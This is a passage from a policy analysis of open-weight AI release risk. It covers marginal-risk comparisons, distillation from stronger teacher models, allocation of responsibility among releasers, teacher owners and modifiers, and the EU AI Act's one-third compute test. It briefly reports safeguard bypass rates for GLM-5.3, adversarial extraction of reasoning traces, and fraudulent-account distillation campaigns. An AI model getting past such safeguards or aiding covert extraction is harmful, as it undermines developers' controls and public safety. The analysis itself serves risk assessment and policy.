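Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. To partly correct for this, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing added.

This omission strengthens the study's conclusion about marginal risk, since better-trained rivals would have reduced any lead that gpt-oss had. But it makes the absolute risk more worrying, because the open models already in circulation may have been closer to a dangerous level than their scores suggest, and the study can't show how close.

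The comparison with o3 has a different bias, because its baseline is probably too strong. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. A real attacker would probably get less, because OpenAI can monitor and close accounts. A model that scores below this version of o3 could therefore still give attackers more than the public one does.

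The study also measured only the release-day score. o3 already existed, so its help in making the training data counts as a means available at release, even though some of the resulting skill came from o3 and not from the original weights. A finding that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 doesn't show that it would still add little after training on the outputs of 2026 teachers.

### Ten small steps

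The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that each release can be a small step beyond the last while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

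Suppose the best open model scores 35 on the invented hazard test, where the threshold is 60. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points more than the best open model before it. The ninth crosses the threshold with 62, and the tenth scores 65. Each developer can truthfully say its release added only 3 points, although the ten releases together added 30.

The outcome depends on which rule all ten developers follow. Under the last rule in the table, they assume a later teacher will add 20 points to whatever they publish.

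| Rule for publishing | Releases allowed | Highest release-day score |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 points above the best open model at the time | All ten | 65 |
| Release-day score no higher than 60 | The first eight | 59 |
| At most 5 points above the best open model on a fixed date | The first | 38 |
| Expected descendant no higher than 60 | The first | 38 |

No developer ever has to stop under the moving baseline. Under a plain threshold, the ninth developer has to stop, but by then modifiers can use the new teacher to turn the eighth model into a descendant that scores 79. If the developers allow for 20 points of later growth, they have to stop before the second release, which would score 41 and have a descendant that scores 61.

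Measurement error makes the moving baseline even weaker. Some confidence intervals in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide, so it was hard to tell whether two models were comparable. With tests that imprecise, all ten developers might report no clear difference from existing models. Comparing the tenth model with the original 35-point one would show a 30-point gap, but a rule that looks only at the latest models gives nobody a reason to make that comparison.

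### How fast the open baseline rises

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier releases fall in a similar range, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

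Other measurements give longer gaps in some areas. The research group Epoch AI lists its estimates since 2025 in *Open-weight models*, and Barry gives the group's October 2026 figure for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

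| Measurement | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months; 6 for the best American model |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
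| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

If open models do unusually well on public benchmarks, whose questions their developers could have seen, a releaser who doesn't also use private tests may overrate the alternatives and so underrate what its own model adds. AISI's figure probably underrates the open models, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Figures for biology are scarcer, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and cybersecurity.

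If open models stay four months behind closed models, the open baseline rises as fast as closed models improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months and 8 points on its capability index. This suggests that closed models had been gaining about 2 points a month, and that the open baseline would rise at a similar rate if the gap held.

In cybersecurity, the baseline set by open models clearly rose a long way in 14 months. In August 2025, gpt-oss couldn't get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop. The tests are different, so the results can't be used to calculate the size of the improvement.

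Open models' capabilities don't always improve in small steps. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, while none of the other open models in the comparison scored above 5.7. If a hazard test had shown such a jump, a comparison with existing open models would have caught it. Marginal risk is therefore useful for detecting large steps, and the objection to it applies to small ones.

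The gap also means that teachers stronger than a new open model are usually available at its release, so a careful developer would include them in its release-day test, as OpenAI did with o3.

### Whether holding back changes anything

Developers can reply, sometimes correctly, that withholding a model achieves little if others have published its equal. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for 27 days when Amazon released Ergo, and it scored higher than Ergo on Raschka's index. Withholding Ergo would have made little difference to someone who wanted the most capable open model.

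Which of two models is more capable depends on the task. Amazon reports that Ergo beat Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's private software engineering tests but lost to it on most of the public benchmarks. To show that an equally capable open model is already available, a releaser therefore needs to find one that matches its own model on the relevant hazard test, not just on general scores.

The developer of the leading model can't use this reply. On 3 December, 29 days after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, no other open model had matched it on the index. If its developer had kept the weights private, no open model would have had that level of ability for at least those 29 days. This suggests that it would be more informative to state marginal risk as how much sooner a release makes a dangerous ability openly available.

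In the ten-release example, suppose the releases come a month apart and the ninth developer decides not to publish. The best open score stays at 59 for another month, until the tenth developer improves on it by 3 points and crosses the threshold with 62. The ninth developer's refusal delays the crossing by a month. If every developer who could cross the threshold refused, the score would stay at 59 indefinitely. Each developer can correctly say that its own refusal would only cause a delay, just as each fisherman on the shared lake could say that holding back wouldn't save the fish.

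The value of a delay depends on how people use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, also has strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their account of the delay is consistent with AISI's view that the gap gives defenders time to prepare.

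GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. If Barry's gap of six to seven months is counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would then have had a head start of more than four months over open models of the same strength.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits a claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. Lambert doubts that this would have been a disaster. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration and not a step change, partly because little seemed to have changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's weights came out.

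A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert still largely stood by the claim, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. One month was a short time to look for harm, since an attacker who has found a flaw still has to build an operation around it. Even if Lambert is right about acceleration, four months without those 10,000 discoveries would have been a real loss. In biology, where new defences can take years, a delay of a few months would probably help less.

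### How developers use these comparisons

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Wallace and colleagues describe marginal risk as one factor in the release decision, along with absolute capability, likely threats and available safeguards.

According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta assessed its most recent open release for the most severe risks and found that it met the thresholds its safety framework requires for release. Meta also gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. In its earlier comments to NTIA, Meta had argued that assessors should compare open models with closed ones and with existing technologies. A developer can require a model to pass both the threshold test and this comparison.

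Meta would have had a strong case that substitutes for Muse Spark Open were already available. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. But that argument is irrelevant for a developer that relies on a threshold, because its model passes or fails regardless of what else is available.

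## Deciding who should answer for additions made by others

In the invented example, the 25 points of growth disappear without the teacher's outputs, and also without the modifier, who trains the weights on those outputs. The teacher's owner and the modifier therefore have the same but-for contribution, and a Shapley calculation that included both would give them equal shares. Yet the modifier may have lied to get the outputs while the owner tried hard to protect them. Most people would want to treat the two very differently, and a causal share gives no grounds for that.

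Responsibility for an addition could fall on whoever acted last, whoever could foresee the addition, whoever could have prevented it, or whoever can still correct it. Whether the releaser, the teacher's owner or the modifier is responsible often depends on which of these four standards is used.

### The last person to act

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré examined how courts and ordinary people pick out one cause from many. In one of their examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. As the flames are dying, B deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Both acts were necessary for the fire, but we would say that B caused it. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, we would say that A did. For Hart and Honoré, A escapes responsibility only if someone else intervenes freely, knowing the facts and intending the result.

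A modifier who sets out to build a weapons assistant is like B, which puts the releaser and the teacher's owner in A's position. Most modifiers have no such aim. Someone who distils a teacher to improve a model's mathematics may raise its hazard score by accident. That modifier acts freely but doesn't intend the hazard and may not know about it, so the modifier's act doesn't clearly displace the releaser's.

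Someone else usually acts after the modifier, too. If a criminal uses the modified model to break into a hospital's computers, the modifier can make the same excuse as the releaser, that someone else acted later.

Hart and Honoré also recognise that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator who was alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Whether a modifier's act excuses the releaser therefore depends on whether the releaser should have guarded against modifiers, not just on who acted last.

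The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of principles for American courts, states the same idea as a general rule. People are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful, whether or not someone else acted later. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, and she drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter isn't liable for the broken toe, because the reason not to give her the gun was that she might shoot someone. If she had shot someone, the hunter couldn't escape liability by saying that she pulled the trigger.

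If a release was careless because modifiers could easily turn the weights into a biological hazard, the releaser can't use the fact that a modifier did so as an excuse. But if it was careless only because the weights had memorised private medical records, the rule wouldn't make the releaser liable for a later gain in hacking ability. In both cases, somebody first has to show that the release was careless, because a releaser can expect some gains in capability and still have taken reasonable care.

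Under this rule, a dangerous descendant would fall outside the risk that made weak protection careless if the only reason to prevent copying were to protect the revenue of the teacher's owner. But AI companies now describe copying as a danger to the public. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, has a section on why distillation is a safety issue. A company that has published such a statement can hardly argue that its precautions were meant only to protect its revenue.

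### What each party could foresee

Distillation is now so routine that a releaser can't reasonably be surprised by it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 derived from Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The commentary cites these figures as evidence that open models are useful. A releaser who takes credit for useful descendants can't reasonably claim that a dangerous one was unforeseeable.

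The size of a gain is harder to predict. In the invented example, attributing only the forecast gain to the release left out 10 of the 25 points of growth. Tort law is usually stricter, because liability depends on whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its extent. Under that approach, a careless releaser who should have expected dangerous gains from distillation would be liable for harm from all 25 points, while one who could not have expected them would be liable for none of it.

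Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's models as early as 2024. A company selling access to a leading model in 2026 therefore knows that others may train on its answers, though it can't know which released weights they will start from.

Whoever modifies the model is best placed to foresee what it will be able to do, since they choose the weights, the teacher and the questions, and can test the result. An amateur who doesn't think to run a hazard test may honestly foresee no danger. Failing to foresee it is a weak excuse for a professional team, which should know that better general reasoning can bring dangerous abilities with it.

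### Who could have prevented it

The releaser can act to prevent a dangerous descendant only before release. It can filter the training data, fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it gets, or keep the weights private. It can't control the teachers that other companies build later. The modifier can usually prevent the problem most easily, by testing the descendant and not publishing it if the score is too high.

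The teacher's owner can't control what people do with answers they already have, but it can influence who gets them and how much a student can learn from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to alter a model's written reasoning so that students learn significantly less from it, without making the teacher less accurate.

OpenAI has reported progress with its own precautions. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, so hiding the reasoning should reduce what a copier gains. OpenAI designed and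 reported these tests itself, and a determined copier may find approaches that OpenAI didn't try.

Such precautions also have drawbacks. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a more general trade-off between preventing misuse and making AI products easy to use. An owner may be copied even after taking every reasonable precaution, but it can no longer treat copying as beyond its control. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that there was a technological way to solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

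AI Frontiers points out that people outside this chain can also prevent harm. Companies that synthesise DNA can control dangerous orders, and cybersecurity firms can fix flaws a model might exploit. This is a good argument against treating the model's developer as the only safeguard, but a releaser can rely less on these defences when the descendant's abilities improve faster than they do.

### Who can still correct it

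Both sides in the dispute over open models agree that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post on the company's website that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Microsoft's letter in support of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies also signed it.

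It makes more sense to expect extra care beforehand from anyone about to do something they can't undo than to excuse them afterwards. Taken literally, the fourth standard would excuse the releaser, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but the releaser chose to give up the ability to correct its mistakes. It also keeps some duties after release, such as warning people about a dangerous descendant, helping defenders prepare and applying what it has learned to its next release.

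The owner of a teacher model can limit further copying by closing accounts and changing what the model reveals. It can't recall answers that someone has already saved, just as a releaser can't recall published weights. The modifier can shut down a descendant that runs only on its own servers, but if it publishes the descendant's weights, it becomes a releaser and loses that option.

### The case for charging the releaser

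Both sides accept that other people will probably train the weights on the outputs of better teachers, and that nobody will be able to recall the weights when they do. The argument for holding the releaser responsible for later gains is that it can act on this knowledge only before publication, so it will never account for those gains unless it has to do so then.

There is also a practical reason to assign precautions to the releaser, which is usually a known company with staff who can run tests. A modifier may be anonymous, have no money or live beyond the reach of any court that would take the case. However, being easy to find doesn't make the releaser more blameworthy.

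Amodei's post supports the premises of this case, but he does not draw its conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the dispute followed the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against open models, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter defending them.

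Amodei opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but also wrote that open models may present a higher risk than closed ones because applying guardrails to them or monitoring their use is very difficult. Amodei's post proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doesn't specify whether the test should allow for later teachers. Without that allowance, the invented release would pass with its score of 40 and reach 65 afterwards.

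Anthropic's models are closed and compete with open ones, and some critics had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. That is a reason to check its claims about risk, but its claim about irreversibility needs little checking because its competitors signed a letter agreeing with it.

### The case against

The releaser doesn't choose the later teachers and may not know they exist. Suppose a new teacher appears each year and adds another 10 points to the best descendant of the invented release. If the releaser had to answer for all later progress, its responsibility would grow from 25 points to 35 and then 45, although it had done nothing since publication. A careful developer could then publish a model only if no future teacher could make it dangerous. Probably no one could identify such a model unless it was too weak to be useful.

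AI Frontiers makes a related argument about liability for what third parties do with a model. Closed developers can comply with liability rules more easily because they control how people use their models. Open developers have no such control and could face liability of uncertain size, with no clear way to avoid it. Some would therefore not publish their models, and their users would depend on a few companies that sell access. The signatories of the industry letter add that universities and small firms would lose models they can adapt and run themselves, and that defenders need capable models to find and fix security flaws.

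Some of this case is weaker than it was. In August 2025, AI Frontiers said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is hard to maintain now that GLM-5.3 has developed working attacks on Firefox. Amodei also doubts that access always favours defenders, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. Losing useful releases still matters, but developers now have to weigh that loss against a more serious danger.

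The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluations and a documented release decision that accounts for "known and foreseeable risks". Training on a stronger teacher is clearly one of those risks, so someone who opposes unlimited responsibility can still accept responsibility for capability gains that a competent forecaster would have expected.

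The most defensible position seems to be that the releaser should answer for later gains that were foreseeable and that it could have reduced with reasonable care, for example by filtering its data or publishing a weaker model. It shouldn't answer for every gain that anyone adds to its weights, because it could do nothing to meet a responsibility that broad.

### Reports of copying and the replies to them

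The case against holding the releaser responsible places more responsibility on the teacher model's owner, but some owners say others took their models' outputs by deception. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Accused laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
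|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using its technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, describes a later and larger accusation, in which Anthropic attributed over 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP cautions that all these counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

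On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the company's timeline. OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. The company attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more, citing security reasons.

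OpenAI's November account is about its defences. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI called on Congress to legislate and that, by OpenAI's own statement, it bans thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

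The accused and their defenders dispute this. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian replying sarcastically that, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

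Xian's reply is effective against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs alone, but weaker against the broader accusation. Fable 5 had first launched on 9 June, and 15 days might be enough for a final round of training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

Shen cites outside experts who called the White House's accusation "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Others find the complaint hypocritical. *distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter article on AI and copyright, compares the companies' objections with authors' and publishers' complaints that AI companies used their work without permission to build competing products.

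None of the counts measures how much the copied outputs improved a model. Sixteen million exchanges might have added a great deal or very little, depending on the questions and on what the student could already do. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't distinguish gains due to distillation from those due to the Chinese companies' own engineering. Counting exchanges therefore can't prove Anthropic's causal claim that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

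### Whether being copied reduces the owner's share

Suppose the modifier in the invented example got the teacher's outputs through false accounts. The teacher's causal contribution is still 25 points, because the student learns the same amount from the answers however the modifier obtained them. When assigning responsibility, however, the last-actor standard favours the owner, because the modifier acted deliberately and deceived the owner. Foreseeability helps the owner much less, since companies have known about this kind of copying for years.

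What the owner did to prevent copying should carry the most weight. Forbidding it in the terms of service doesn't stop customers who are willing to lie, and an owner that does nothing more is a little like the decorator who left the door unlocked. An owner that checks its customers, investigates suspicious accounts and limits what its model reveals has a much stronger claim to a reduced share of the responsibility. Its duty continues after it discovers the copying. In OpenAI's account, almost four weeks passed between the first activity and the full disruption, and whether that was too slow depends on when the company could have recognised the pattern.

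If the teacher's owner answers for less because the modifier deceived it, the modifier should answer for the difference. The releaser of the original weights had no part in the deception, and its responsibility shouldn't grow because someone else broke a contract. The releaser could still answer for capability gains it should have foreseen, whether or not the teacher's owner had agreed.

The reported campaigns differ from the invented example in that Moonshot trains its own Kimi models and publishes their weights. If it trained one of them on Claude's answers before release, the gains were already in the published weights. They would count towards that model's release-day score, not its growth, and Moonshot would have to answer for them as the releaser, whichever model was the teacher.

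Many owners allow distillation in some circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, such as adapting a model for the life sciences, from the adversarial kind. *Antidistillation Sampling* notes that OpenAI has offered customers distillation as a service. The owner's responsibility depends on what it agreed to and how much control it kept.

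| The teacher's owner | Did it agree? | Could it have prevented the training? | Can it stop further use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the weights and invited distillation | Yes | Only before publishing | No |
| Lets approved customers distil through its own service | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes, for new outputs |
| Forbids distillation and takes strong precautions | No | Sometimes | Partly |
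| Forbids distillation but rarely checks | No | Often | Partly, if it starts checking |

R1 puts DeepSeek in the first row. DeepSeek invited such training, so it can't treat the training as an intervention it had no part in. It also published the weights, which lets anyone generate as many new answers as they can afford without an account that DeepSeek could close. An owner like this makes two irreversible contributions, a base that modifiers can train and a teacher they can use on any other base. It should consider the foreseeable effects of both before publishing.

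However, a modifier who publishes a descendant model without testing it for hazards is responsible for that omission, even if every owner in the chain agreed to the training. DeepSeek's licence, for example, allows people to train models on R1's answers, but DeepSeek hasn't tested those models for them.

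## How laws assign responsibility for modified and distilled models

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also had to decide when a modifier takes over legal duties from a releaser. Most of their rules are based on the computing power used in the later training, which is fairly easy to estimate but a poor guide to how dangerous a model has become. None of the rules uses a hazard score, so a descendant can cross a danger threshold without any change in who is legally responsible for it.

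### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the organisation that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. A company outside the EU that uploads free weights to a public website can be a provider too.

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate others. Open-source providers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic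 risk.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the compute used for the modification was "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

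A modifier who crosses that threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission justifies this partly on the grounds that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is close to the standard defended above for releasers, but the amount of compute a modification uses doesn't indicate what a releaser can foresee. Any releaser can predict that somebody will train its weights on a better teacher's answers, which takes very little compute, but it may not foresee how much danger this adds.

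It is less clear who is responsible for a modification below the one-third threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines address this. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for a change it didn't make. The guidelines also give some reason to think otherwise, because they treat later training as part of a model's lifecycle when the provider does it or has it done, but "different considerations" apply when someone else does it. On that reading, possibly no one is responsible for a small modification by an unrelated party.

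### What the Commission counts as compute

The annex to the guidelines gives two ways to count compute. For a model without systemic risk, only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. For a model that poses systemic risk, or to find out whether it does, the provider has to count cumulative compute, which includes nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

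| Compute spent on | Does it count towards the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Training weights that the model inherited from another model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher | No |
| Testing the model | No |

If a teacher writes 100 answers and the modifier keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the descendant's total, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. The official list of exclusions includes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", and this applies even where teacher and student are the same model. A teacher that took a hundred times as much compute to train as the base would therefore add only the compute used to generate its answers, or nothing if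 those answers are public.

Inherited weights get the opposite treatment, which can leave a gap in responsibility. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and a modifier adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the modifier has added only a sixth of the original compute, too little to become the provider, and the releaser's own model never crossed the threshold. The guidelines don't appear to give anyone the duty to assess the modified model's systemic risk, unless the Commission designates that model.

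The one-third test also applies to each modification separately. If ten modifiers each train the previous one's model with a tenth of the original compute, they double the total compute, but none becomes a provider under this test. The guidelines' section on modifiers does not add such steps together.

### How far distillation falls below one-third

For ordinary large language models, the annex offers a simple estimate of training compute:

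compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens and releases it. A modifier then trains the model further, making two passes over 800,000 samples, about the scale of DeepSeek's distillation runs. We assume each sample is 8,000 tokens long.

- Original training: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations
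- Tokens used in tuning: 2 × 800,000 × 8,000 = 12.8 billion
- Tuning: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 operations
- Share of the original: 0.07%

The modifier would need about 470 times as much training to reach one-third. The assumed sample length hardly matters, because samples ten times as long would raise the share to only 0.7%. Yet training on roughly this scale raised the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter descendant on a mathematics competition from near zero to 72.6%.

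Including the compute the teacher used to generate the answers would raise the share only to 0.3%. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours creating its whole set of samples, or about 8.9 × 10^21 operations at the speed and utilisation that the annex assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip. Because this base model is below 10^25 operations, that compute wouldn't count anyway.

The number of parameters appears in both lines of the calculation and cancels out, leaving the number of tokens the modifier used divided by the number the releaser used. The European Commission chose a relative test partly so that modifiers of large and small models would be treated equally. But the test measures how much text a modifier used and ignores how much the model learned from it. A modifier who trains on 800 excellent examples, as with LIMO-v2, is further from the threshold than one who trains on a billion tokens of poor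 text.

When the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. For the 32-billion-parameter base, this would lower the threshold from 1.2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, a factor of about 35. The distillation run would still use only 7% of the lower threshold.

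The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls it primarily forward-looking. In its published answers to common questions, it presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. This is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but it works less well for limiting hazards because cheap and effective modifications fall outside the rules.

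In this example, the releaser may have no duty to look for hazards either. Its base model took 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, below the 10^25 threshold, so the extra duties for systemic risk don't apply unless the Commission designates the model. If the hypothetical release that scored 40 had been this size, its descendant could reach 65 without the Act requiring anyone to test for hazards.

### Proposals to look at risk as well as compute

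Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", checking whether a modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They rank distillation as the most extensive kind of customisation, above ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the compute test treats it as a negligible change. Consequence scanning might at least detect a gain of 25 hazard points. But modifiers would have to run hazard tests to find out whether the rules apply to them, and many amateurs couldn't.

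Hacker and Holweg also suggest a way to tell who is at fault for a harmful output. The provider keeps a copy of the base model, and testers try to reproduce the output on it. If the base model doesn't show the problem under standard test conditions, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation.

This is the comparison that removes the teacher, and it has the same bias. The invented base model alone scores below the threshold, so the modifier would be responsible for every point above the base's score, including the 15 that needed both the weights and the teacher. "Standard test conditions" could increase the bias, because a tester who didn't fine-tune the base first would score it at 34 instead of 40 and attribute 31 points of growth to the modifier instead of 25.

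### The European rules since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers since 2 August 2026. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to recall a model from the market, but a recall does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so anyone who modifies a model would be unwise to ignore them.

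The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists delays to the rules on high-risk systems, a ban on apps that create fake nude images and several other changes, none of them to the test for modifiers. (Mayer Brown also gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently by mistake, since the official text carries the date 18 July 2025.)

The Commission's AI Office has also answered questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office said that whether duties shift depends on how extensive the modification is and who controls the resulting system. The office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies so far, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

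### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers consider a model's later gains before releasing it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

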